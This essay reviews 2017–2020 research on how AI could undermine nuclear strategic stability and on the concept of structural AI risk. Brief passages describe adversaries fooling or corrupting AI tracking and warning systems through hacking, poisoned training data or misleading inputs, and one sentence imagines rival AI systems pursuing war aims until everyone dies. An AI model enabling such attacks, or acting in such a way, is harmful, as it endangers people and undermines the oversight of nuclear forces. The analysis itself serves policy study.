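# AI and nuclear strategic stability: the research of 2017–2020 as an analysis of structural risk

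## Nuclear deterrence, second strikes and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence is the use of a retaliatory threat to dissuade another state from attacking. The threat works only if the state making it could still retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. Strategic stability is the condition in which rival nuclear states have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or build up their forces. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at several institutions, chiefly the RAND Corporation in the United States and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), asked whether artificial intelligence could weaken strategic stability even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused it. They worried mainly that better tracking of missiles and submarines would lead governments to doubt their own ability to retaliate. The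 ideas behind that worry date mostly from the late 1950s.

### The capability to strike second

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence "is not automatic". He thought many Western commentators of the 1950s were seriously mistaken to assume that once two enemies both had nuclear weapons, neither would dare to attack. An arsenal that looks formidable in peacetime may not exist an hour after the enemy has fired, so deterrence depends on the part of the force that would survive and get through the enemy's defences.

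Wohlstetter took his example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who imagined that the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere argued that aggression would still be folly because ten hydrogen bombs do terrible damage. Wohlstetter replied that this assumes the bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance of any one of them surviving was about one in a million.

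Wohlstetter then set out six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must run through years of peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Its leaders must make the decision to retaliate and communicate it.
4. The weapons must reach enemy territory.
5. They must penetrate the enemy's active defences.
6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

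An attacker can study all six hurdles and target the weakest. The later writing on AI is mostly about survival and the decision to retaliate, though it also covers the peacetime hurdle (accidents, false alarms). Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still cites Wohlstetter for the concept, along with a 1959 article on surprise attack by the economist Thomas Schelling.

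### Mutual assured destruction

When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, any all-out attack ends in the ruin of both societies. This is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes it as "a condition, rather than a strategy". Neither superpower set out to make itself vulnerable, and both tried to escape this condition. Ronald Reagan called on scientists to build a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, while the Soviet Union developed an elaborate civil defence programme.

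The distinction matters because a condition, unlike a strategy, can lapse without anybody deciding to give it up, for instance because sensors improve. A government that tries to escape mutual vulnerability, for what it regards as defensive reasons, may also look to its rival as if it is preparing to strike first.

MAD also left many problems of Cold War strategy unsolved. If Washington could threaten only all-out nuclear war, a conventional Soviet invasion of western Europe would have forced it to choose between surrender and catastrophe. American planners therefore developed a doctrine of assured retaliation, which promised a response scaled to the provocation, and built a very large arsenal to make the promise believable to allies. The British defence minister Denis Healey estimated that deterring the Russians took only five per cent credibility, while reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five.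 The same arsenal alarmed Soviet leaders, who suspected that the Americans wanted a first-strike capability. Credibility always varied between commitments, and Geist and Lohn expect new technology to weaken deterrence first where credibility is already low, as with some of the promises to protect allies.

### Hiding the weapons and finding them

Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Missiles in silos are the obvious targets because silos don't move. As missiles became more accurate, silos stopped offering much protection, and nuclear states shifted weapons to ballistic missile submarines and to mobile launchers, the road or rail vehicles that carry a missile and survive by moving.

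A mobile launcher changes position regularly, so an attacker who cannot track it continuously has to bombard the whole area where it might be. Geist and Lohn note that this is practical only if the attacker can narrow that area down. Cold War plans against Soviet launchers therefore combined bombardment with intelligence about the launchers' patterns of movement. A submarine on patrol relies on the sea to hide it. Both weapons are protected mainly because the attacker does not know where they are. But as early as 1958, Wohlstetter warned that moving missiles around by truck would raise the risk of accidents and cause political trouble in the countries whose roads they used.

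Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an adversary, reduces this ignorance. The idea of using AI for ISR dates back at least to the late 1980s, when an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, to turn reconnaissance data on Soviet mobile launchers into targeting plans for crewed B-2 bombers. The technology of the time was not capable of such tasks, but Geist and Lohn were interested in the possibility that newer methods might be.

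A state that no longer trusts its weapons to survive an attack can also plan to fire them before the attack lands, a posture called launch under attack. Geist and Lohn interpret Russia's Sarmat missile partly in this light. Around 2000, Moscow expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Fears that the United States could track the mobile missiles seem to have changed its mind, and Russia began investing in a heavy silo-based missile again. Sarmat's silo would probably not withstand a first strike without an additional defensive system, so the missile is most useful if launched early.

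Launch under attack places heavy demands on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. Leaders must rely on the warning and decide within minutes, and NC3 must transmit their orders before the enemy warheads arrive. If they planned to ride out the attack instead, they could wait for proof that it was real.

### Kinds of stability, and how they conflict

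Geist and Lohn define strategic stability in general terms, as the situation in which adversaries lack a significant incentive for provocative behaviour. They then divide it by time scale:

- **First-strike stability** holds when no state can attack out of the blue without significant fear of devastating retaliation.
- **Crisis stability** concerns the prevention or control of escalation once a confrontation has begun, as over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s.
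- **Arms race stability** holds when neither side's military capabilities leave an inequality that the other could exploit, so that neither feels driven to enlarge or change its forces.

A measure that protects against one route to nuclear war can make another more likely. Suppose, for example, that a state arranged for its missiles to launch without further orders once it had suffered a nuclear attack. This would be close to ideal against a surprise attack, because killing the leadership would gain the attacker nothing. But it would be terrible in a crisis, when both governments are moving nuclear forces as signals and neither wants to be seen backing down. A limited strike or a sensor fault could then launch all the missiles at once, with no one able to stop them.

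The Soviet Union came close to building such a system. It reportedly considered a fully automatic version, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", but seems to have preferred Perimetr, which would keep a human in the decision by passing launch authority to field commanders. Horowitz notes that accounts still conflict on how Perimetr worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Two years after the RAND study, the main SIPRI study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), defined crisis stability as the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability as the absence of an incentive to build up a nuclear force. SIPRI's "crisis stability" is broader than RAND's because it also covers surprise attack. The dilemma over automatic retaliation therefore falls within a single term, where it is easier to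 miss. Rivals with equal forces today may still have an incentive to build more if one of them expects the other's sensors to improve, and SIPRI's definition of arms race stability captures this better than RAND's.

A second group at RAND, Chivvis, Radin and colleagues, define strategic stability differently in *Strengthening Strategic Stability with Russia*, as the probability of a strategic nuclear exchange. Zolotarev writes in *Strategic Stability Revisited* (2017) that the concept Moscow and Washington agreed on in 1990 rested on neither side having a motive to strike first. Horowitz concedes that strategic stability is much clearer in the abstract than in specific cases.

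### Podvig's objection

Boulanin and colleagues add to their definition a sentence from Podvig (2012) about countries being confident that no adversary can undermine their deterrent. The choice is a little odd, because Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, wrote the sentence while arguing that strategic stability is a myth.

Podvig cites American intelligence estimates from the early 1980s that, after a Soviet surprise attack, the surviving American bombers, land-based missiles or submarines could each on their own destroy about 70 per cent of Soviet economic value. Officials still worried that this might not deter the Soviet Union. In a Soviet document from the late 1980s, the drafters expected retaliation to destroy about 80 targets in the United States, and they appeared content with that. The Soviet Union had more than 10,000 strategic warheads at the time. Podvig concludes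 that governments base the number of weapons they say they need on the number they already have. He adds that even a small probability of one nuclear weapon arriving is a very strong deterrent.

Podvig's other evidence is historical. In the late 1970s American strategists considered the vulnerability of land-based missiles so serious that the new MX missile would have to be moved around the country to escape attack. A few years later the United States put the MX in silos, which were as vulnerable as before, and the controversy faded. Russia's alarm about missile defence has likewise come and gone as its relations with Washington have changed. In Podvig's view, whether a threat counts as destabilising depends on politics, and the dependable remedy is a relationship in which states choose to leave such threats out of their calculations.

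This history is persuasive about peacetime planning, when officials have years to decide what to worry about. It is weaker evidence about how a leader would act in a crisis, with only minutes to decide and a belief that the missiles may not survive them. The remark about a single weapon is a bigger problem for the AI argument, because if one warhead that might get through is enough, sensors that find most of a rival's launchers change very little. Wohlstetter's arithmetic only partly answers this, since ten bombers at fixed bases are a far easier target than submarines at sea. Geist and Lohn's premise is nearly the opposite of Podvig's. They argue that AI can do harm merely by casting doubt on the credibility of retaliation "at some level of conflict", even if the doubt is not well founded. The disagreement is about what leaders would believe and how they would act on it, so a count of surviving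 warheads does not settle it.

### What "AI" meant, and the setting

These researchers used "AI" in a narrower sense than is common now. Geist and Lohn use it informally for recent and expected advances in computing, above all deep neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns from examples. They list three applications: analysing ISR data, controlling autonomous sensor platforms and recognising targets automatically. Boulanin and colleagues consider only "narrow" AI, programs that carry out one kind of task and become unreliable outside it. They focus on machine learning and autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to execute a task without human input, and treat general-purpose AI as science fiction for the foreseeable future. Both groups also considered software that would advise commanders, but the leading showcase for AI at the time was AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go.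 Horowitz sees the recent literature turning to large language models, which generate text, but these came into wide use only later, and the argument about tracking does not depend on them.

Geist and Lohn counted nine nuclear-armed states in several overlapping rivalries, compared with six during the Cold War, five of which had the Soviet Union as their main enemy. SIPRI examined only eight, because Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Arms control treaties were already weakening when Geist and Lohn wrote, and the most important, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). No agreement replaced it, and Tuoi Tre's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* reported that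 the Kremlin was still calling for talks in October. In November 2026 Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

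## What makes a risk structural

If better sensors led a frightened government to fire its missiles in a crisis, a war could begin without any machine malfunctioning or anyone using AI maliciously. In the late 2010s, analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend, and misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to do harm. Such a war does not clearly fit either category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out a great deal. They wrote the article that February for Lawfare, an American national security publication. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

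### The last step of a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the labels "misuse" and "accident" describe only the last step in the chain of causes that leads to harm. People worried about misuse look at the person who abused the technology and tend to propose keeping dangerous tools away from such people or punishing them, while people worried about accidents look at the system that failed and tend to propose more careful engineering. These measures are sensible, but the chain is often much longer, and a government that looks only at the end of it will miss earlier places to intervene.

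Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways of 1914. According to a prominent interpretation of the origins of the First World War, railway schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves, but were unsure of their neighbours' plans, therefore had to commit early. The railways may have made the war more likely and larger, even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered. If one government's ambitions were to blame, the railways are a poor example, though the general point would still hold.

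Social scientists call the environment and incentives that people face "structure", as opposed to "agency", which is what particular people choose to do. A risk is structural if it arises because a technology changes this structure, even if the technology works as intended and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking, for example, whether a technology makes defensive preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, adds to uncertainty, or makes a competition look winner-take-all. Missile tracking does at least the first of these, since a satellite that watches a rival's launchers for signs of an attack can also help target them.

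### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to ask how AI changes structure, and in particular whether it could push even competent, well-intentioned decision-makers into harmful or risky choices. They also want analysts to ask how existing structures affect the decisions people make about AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that analysts had so far expressed the concern about AI's effect on structure most clearly in work on nuclear strategic stability. AI might allow some states to track missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them. A rival that feared this would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The fighting that followed might not involve AI, but AI would still have raised the risk of nuclear war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this scenario "illustrative" and left open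 how plausible it was. They also mentioned possible effects outside the nuclear field. If AI helps hackers more than defenders, states will be more tempted to break into each other's networks in advance. If it favours large firms, markets may become monopolies.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate how structure affects AI with the crash in early 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an ordinary accident. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving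 unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks with safety came from the engineers' career concerns and from the market.

Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve competitive pressure by imposing the same rules on every competitor, but states have no comparable authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons could fail, but he worried that a competitor's speed might leave the United States no choice but to adopt them.

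### The counterfactual test

The terms "accident" and "misuse" both suggest that one agent's conduct should change, for example that an engineer should have been more careful or that a criminal should not have had access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start instead from the assumption that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely affect the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. A risk is therefore structural to the extent that changing one agent's behaviour would leave it largely unchanged.

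The 2019 article offers this as a way of looking at risks, not as a definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and "alignment" means, roughly, that a system does what its developers intend.) Under the 2025 definition a risk is either structural or not, while "to the extent that" allows degrees. Degrees are more useful for the nuclear case, as five examples show.

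Suppose first that a faulty sensor reports missiles that do not exist, as a Soviet warning system did in 1983. A better sensor would remove this false alarm, and a more sceptical officer might too, so it is an accident risk and scores low on the test. But much of the danger that the alarm starts a war is structural, because it comes from launch under attack, a posture that a government would not need if it were confident that its weapons would survive.

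Suppose an intruder feeds false data to the warning system. This looks like plain misuse, since keeping the intruder out would remove the danger. But if twenty groups could do the same, stopping one would achieve little, and it would be more useful to ask why breaking in had become so easy. The intruder might also be a rival state that entered the network years earlier because it feared being at a disadvantage in a future crisis. Its motive would then be partly defensive, and the case would closely resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry about states breaking into each other's networks in advance.

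The standard nuclear case is a tracker that works and frightens a rival. More careful engineering would not help, because a more reliable tracker is more frightening. If one analyst refused to operate it, the ministry would find another. The rival's leader could decide to stay calm, but has a reason not to if they believe their missiles may not survive the night. A change by any one person would therefore do little good. It is harder to say whether a change by one of the two governments would help.

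A tracker that does not work can still pose a structural risk if a rival believes in it, because the phrase "even if it works as intended" in the definition does not require the technology to work. Geist and Lohn had already argued that doubt about retaliation could be enough to do harm. If this were an accident, repairing the tracker ought to reduce the risk, but repairing it would only make the rival's fear correct. The owner could admit that the tracker is useless, but the rival would have little reason to believe the admission, and the owner might prefer to be overestimated. The useless tracker is therefore a clearer example of structural risk than a working one, since even scrapping it may leave the fear in place.

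Finally, a state might field an autonomous weapon before testing it properly because it thinks a rival is about to do the same. If the weapon then hits the wrong target, investigators will find a software fault and classify the event as an accident. If the state had held back, its own weapon would have harmed nobody, but the rival would still be preparing to field one, and both militaries would still feel pressure to hurry. The case resembles the Uber crash, except that no regulator can require both states to test their weapons first.

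The categories overlap, because the same event can have a fault as its last step and a rivalry as its main cause. The Uber crash also shows that the test has to be about the level of risk, not a single event. One engineer who left the brake enabled would have prevented that death, so the crash would not count as structural if the test were about the event. But a different engineer in the same job, under the same chief executive, might well have turned the brake off too. A reasonable test is therefore to ask whether another person in the same situation would be likely to do the same thing.

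### What if one country could remove most of the danger?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered the nuclear case the clearest example of structural risk, but they do not discuss a situation in which it would fail the test. Suppose that only one state, say the United States, has the satellites, submarines and computing power to threaten another large power's retaliatory forces. (The section on tracking considers how far any state really has this ability.) The United States could then remove most of the danger by not building the system to track those forces. If its restraint cut the risk by nine tenths, the risk would hardly be one that "changing one agent's behaviour would leave largely unchanged".

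One possible answer, though not a very good one, is that a state is not a single agent, since it contains a legislature, armed services, intelligence agencies and contractors. The phrase "one person's behaviour" in the 2025 definition gives this answer some support.

A president can cancel a programme, and a government counts as one actor for most purposes in nuclear strategy. If analysts could always avoid the test by dividing an actor into smaller parts, every decision by a large organisation would count as structural.

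American restraint would reduce the danger only if the rival could see it and believe it, because the danger comes from the rival's fear. A promise not to use satellites and computers against missile launchers is hard to check, since many of the same systems would serve for conventional war and ordinary intelligence work. A rival designing a submarine that will be at sea for decades also has to consider what later American governments might do. Under the replacement version of the test, a new president who faces the same rivals and receives the same military advice may well restart the programme. To lower the risk reliably, restraint has to be verifiable by the other side, and verification usually requires both sides to cooperate.

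The number of rivalries matters too, since restraint in Washington would do nothing directly about fears between India and Pakistan.

This answer only partly defends the nuclear case, because it shows that one-sided restraint would probably achieve less than nine tenths, not that it would achieve nothing. The more one state dominates, and the more easily it can demonstrate restraint, the less structural the risk becomes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that when a situation pushes people towards risky action, coordinated changes in behaviour are often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. If one state holds most of the relevant capability, however, persuading that state may achieve more than negotiations among all nine nuclear-armed states, and it shouldn't use the structural label as a reason to wait for the others.

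### A category or a way of looking

People who adopted the concept soon disagreed about what kind of concept it was. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue that structure is primarily a perspective, not a list of risks. Because one can look for structural causes behind any risk, they think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can instead ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it. This view fits the five nuclear examples well, since they all have structural causes but differ in how much those causes matter.

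They do allow two loose groups, which follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include the nuclear case, because the immediate cause of the harm may have nothing to do with AI. The second name is accurate, but it may make it harder to interest AI specialists in nuclear war. Sam Clarke later commented on the post that the labels mostly added confusing abstraction. He preferred to say that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

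David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, applies the concept more broadly. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural in the way climate change is. He argues that "accident" suggests an unforeseeable mishap and "misuse" suggests a villain, while the most likely scenario is that developers knowingly accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

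Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To him, "structural" was the word that sounded as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. It applies directly to the dominant-power problem, where a word chosen to draw attention to incentives may draw it away from the actor best placed to change them. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended distinguishing what designers intend from what they don't, but agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined two countries whose AI systems each try to win a war, as their generals want, and together kill everyone. The nuclear argument is similar, but it does not require AI to do any of the fighting.

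Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, attempted a full classification. He defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within a wider social and technical system, including chains of events that feed back on each other, incentives and inequalities of power. He sorts them into three classes:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing conditions that make an AI hazard more likely. A company might release an unsafe model because it fears a competitor.
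- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology and change the conditions around it. Kilian includes the effect of social media algorithms on politics here, and also the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles in which the two kinds of cause strengthen each other, as when distrust between China and the United States leads to export controls on chips, which lead China to speed up its own chip industry.

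The emphasis on feedback adds to the work of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who ask about the two directions of influence separately, but in an arms race the two form a loop. One state's better sensors might lead a rival to adopt launch under attack, which would give the first state a reason to want still better sensors. Nuclear deterrence could therefore go in Kilian's third class as easily as in his second. He admits that sorting causes in this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

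The classification also has a drawback, because Kilian's definition omits the counterfactual test. As an example of an antecedent AI system cause, he gives the use of an AI system to design a biological weapon. Under the test, that is a misuse risk unless a great many people could do it. Once the concept covers nearly every way technology and society affect each other, an analyst can no longer use it to decide whether a particular danger calls for a better machine, a police investigation or a treaty. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) is similarly broad, tracing structural risk to interactions between the parts of a surrounding system, including the rules that shape people's incentives.

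Shah and colleagues later add a different condition. They describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over so long a time that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. The nuclear case meets this condition only if one separates the improvement of sensors from the decision to launch. Sensors improve over years, which governments could use to negotiate, while the decision to launch may take minutes. An analyst who looked only at the crisis would conclude that there was no time to counteract anything, and might put the danger under "mistakes", where Shah and colleagues discuss human control over nuclear weapons. They warn that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything.

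By 2026 writers were also using the word "structural" for risks that had little to do with nuclear weapons. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that let AI systems act on a user's behalf, applies it to what may happen when such systems replace human operators on a large scale and act faster, more uniformly and without human involvement. The study describes these risks as mostly theoretical so far. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses "structural dynamics" for the forces that concentrate market power, such as economies of scale in computing, and observes that technical safeguards on a model cannot resolve them. This also applies to nuclear weapons, since no safeguard inside a program that tracks a country's missiles would reassure that country.

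### The nuclear argument came before the label

Geist and Lohn published their RAND study in 2018, the year before Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective, so calling it an analysis of structural risk applies a later term to it. Geist and Lohn used the language of deterrence, asking whether forces would survive, whether threats of retaliation were credible and whether adversaries had an incentive for provocative behaviour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the nuclear argument from existing work and used it to show readers interested in AI policy what those readers' two categories had missed. Kilian later placed the argument in his classification, citing Geist and Lohn for the distrust that followed Russia's apparent leak about Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone able to carry a thermonuclear warhead.

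It is fair to describe this research as an analysis of structural risk, because strategic stability was already a concept about incentives. Deterrence theorists had never assumed that nuclear war required a malfunction or an irrational leader. They also distinguished between pressure to launch a surprise attack in peacetime, pressure to escalate in a crisis and pressure to build more weapons, whereas the term "structural" covers all three. That distinction is needed to describe the effects of automatic retaliation, which reduces the first pressure but increases the second.

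## The studies of 2017–2020: who was asked and what they concluded

The researchers who developed the nuclear argument had no record of AI in nuclear forces to analyse. They relied on meetings of experts, government publications about military programmes, and reasoning from Cold War cases. The weight their conclusions deserve therefore depends a good deal on who came to the meetings and how open the governments were. Boulanin and colleagues noticed more nuclear scholars studying AI from 2017 onwards, but in 2020 they still found the literature small, rather abstract and too focused on the West.

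### RAND's three workshops

Edward Geist, who had a doctorate in Russian history, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, asked how AI might stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance by 2040. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops for nuclear-security professionals and AI researchers. It paid for them with donations and its own operating income. Geist and Lohn published their study in April 2018.

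Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first workshop in Santa Monica on 1 May. The organisers assumed that relations between states were easier to predict than AI, so they started with politics and offered four scenarios:

- **Resurgent Russia:** New START collapses, and by the early 2030s Russia has a significant lead over the United States in strategic nuclear arms.
- **Rising China:** China gradually expands its arsenal until it matches those of the United States and Russia.
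- **Successful limited use:** Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons against an invading Indian force and persuades India to withdraw.
- **Regional nuclear war:** a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

The participants worked out what forces each state would have and looked for uses of AI that might interest that state. They assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy equipment slowly, but that AI could advance much faster. They seemed to agree that adding advanced AI to these forces would probably make a standoff less stable. They also supposed that every destabilising technology would have a stabilising counter, but the counter might not arrive first. The scenarios were meant to prompt discussion, not to predict events, though New START has since lapsed, as it did in the Russian scenario.

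The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups to discuss whether AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. One group, made up mostly of nuclear experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program produces fakes and a second tries to spot them, so the fakes become steadily more convincing. This group thought that an adversary could fool most machine-learning methods, and that states would use this weakness to hide their launchers. This was only one discussion among a few people, but it suggests that some of the alarm came from people who knew more about nuclear weapons than about AI.

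The San Francisco participants also considered what arms control could teach AI policy. They seemed to agree that the treaties and norms against nuclear proliferation would not transfer, because the two technologies are too different. They also discussed whether governments could control the data, skilled people or computing hardware that AI needs. Several AI researchers argued that hardware might become the limiting factor, because the shortage of skilled people was temporary and training data would matter less as simulations improved. Only a few factories made components such as graphics processing units, the chips used to train most neural networks, and the researchers thought it might be possible to base some kind of control regime on those factories. Many other participants were sceptical, though Geist and Lohn do not give their reasons. American export controls on advanced chips later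 exploited the same bottleneck, but one state imposed those controls on another, rather than rivals agreeing to them.

For missile tracking, participants suggested the more direct step of monitoring and controlling the sensor platforms. A fleet of drones near another country's missile bases is visible, but a chip that helps to find launchers may be identical to one that sorts personal photographs.

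RAND held the third workshop in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Of its 15 participants, eight focused on nuclear issues, five on AI (mostly AI policy, not research) and two on military procurement. Some came from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. When the organisers asked how they would defeat an adversary's tracking system, the participants proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than its AI. They reached no consensus on fooling the AI, possibly because most did not know the techniques. They saw many vulnerabilities in American plans to modernise the nuclear force but no obviously better alternative.

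The Arlington participants disagreed most sharply with the chip-control idea when they discussed arms control for AI itself. Most doubted that it was feasible or desirable, and many thought it would be impossible or require extreme measures such as interning AI researchers. One group was more hopeful about using AI for arms control and suggested that a future system could monitor compliance and rule on violations with no human involved.

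### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Participants across the workshops appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but they disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession. They also agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before its users had learned where it fails.

Geist and Lohn first set aside two extreme futures. If AI research stalled, little would change. If it produced a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans, nuclear strategy would hardly matter, because the machine would either save humanity or destroy it. They then sort the opinions into three camps, which disagree about the futures in between, where AI improves a great deal but still makes mistakes.

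**Complacents** expected AI to be unable to do the tasks that would upset the balance. They thought that even in 2040 there would be too little data to find launchers reliably, and that AI would not be able to tell launchers from decoys. They also tended to think that nuclear escalation decisions were so broad a problem that any machine that made them better than people could also outperform people at everything else. They expected AI to improve efficiency and transparency somewhat but otherwise change little.

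**Alarmists** expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance. Some of them opposed any use of algorithms in nuclear decisions. Some participants had seen earlier attempts to write such algorithms and were uneasy about the results, partly because the programs could not account for the emotional and ethical sides of a decision. Alarmists also argued that a tracking system need only look effective to push a rival into striking first or enlarging its arsenal.

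**Subversionists** concentrated on what an adversary could do to an AI system, for example by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. They thought such attacks would remain effective for a long time, but the attacks could be good or bad for stability. A state that is confident of fooling its rival's tracking system can trust its hidden missiles again, but if it is confident of fooling the rival's warning system, it may decide that it can attack and escape retaliation.

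Complacents and Alarmists could both be right on the main point, because a government could panic about tracking systems that would fail to find most launchers. Better engineering tests would help settle the Complacents' claim that the systems would fail, but assessing the Alarmists' claim that governments would panic requires evidence of what governments believe.

Geist and Lohn warn that their AI participants, though they included some very capable engineers, were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical of their field. The Complacent view may therefore have been underrepresented, which is hard to correct for because Geist and Lohn do not report how many participants were in each camp. The missing numbers also make the reported agreement hard to interpret. People who expect AI to have a negligible effect on the nuclear balance can hardly also believe that AI is likely to wreck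 that balance, so perhaps there were few Complacents, or perhaps they accepted the danger only as a remote possibility.

Lohn and Geist left out much of this disagreement when they summarised their work for general readers in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article presents the Alarmists' case that AI could make governments doubt whether their missiles and submarines would survive. It mentions that an adversary can easily trick AI, but only as a reason not to let AI advise on strategy. It leaves out the three camps and the main technical objection to the Alarmists' case, which is that states could use the same tricks to hide their launchers.

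### SIPRI's regional project

SIPRI organised its research by region. Its two-year project, supported by a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, included workshops in Sweden on Euro-Atlantic relations, in China on East Asia, in Sri Lanka on South Asia and in New York on all the regions. AI experts, scholars and practitioners in arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security took part. The researchers' main hypothesis was that military AI would affect nuclear risk differently from one region to another. They expected the effect to depend on, among other things, the size and sophistication of the arsenals, the speed at which states adopt technology, geography, and how evenly matched the rivals are.

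This design suited the subject better than RAND's in one respect. The argument about second-strike capability depends on what Russian, Chinese or Pakistani leaders would think about another country's technology. RAND held all its workshops in the United States, and the officials it lists came from American departments. Experts from the regions concerned are likely to know more about how those leaders think, even though they are not the leaders themselves.

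SIPRI published a volume of essays for each region before its final report. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the Euro-Atlantic volume of May 2019, has essays by Boulanin, Amadae, Avin and 11 other contributors, including two officials from the United Nations disarmament office, a researcher at the Swedish Defence Research Agency and Horowitz. Shahar Avin worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so there was at least some contact between nuclear specialists and people who study catastrophic risks from technology in general. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume, published in October 2019, and Petr Topychkanov edited the South Asian one, published in April 2020.

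The two Asian volumes covered regions with different kinds of rivalry. In East Asia the central problem is a stronger power's ability to find a weaker one's missiles. Geist and Lohn report that Chinese planners, who rely heavily on mobile missiles, are alarmed that AI could reveal where those missiles are. The United States may want this tracking ability for use against a minor nuclear power, presumably North Korea, but China fears that the technology would develop into a threat to its own forces. In the East Asian volume, Hwang and Kim also raise a concern that falls outside RAND's categories, the environmental impact of nuclear-powered autonomous weapons such as Russia's undersea drone.

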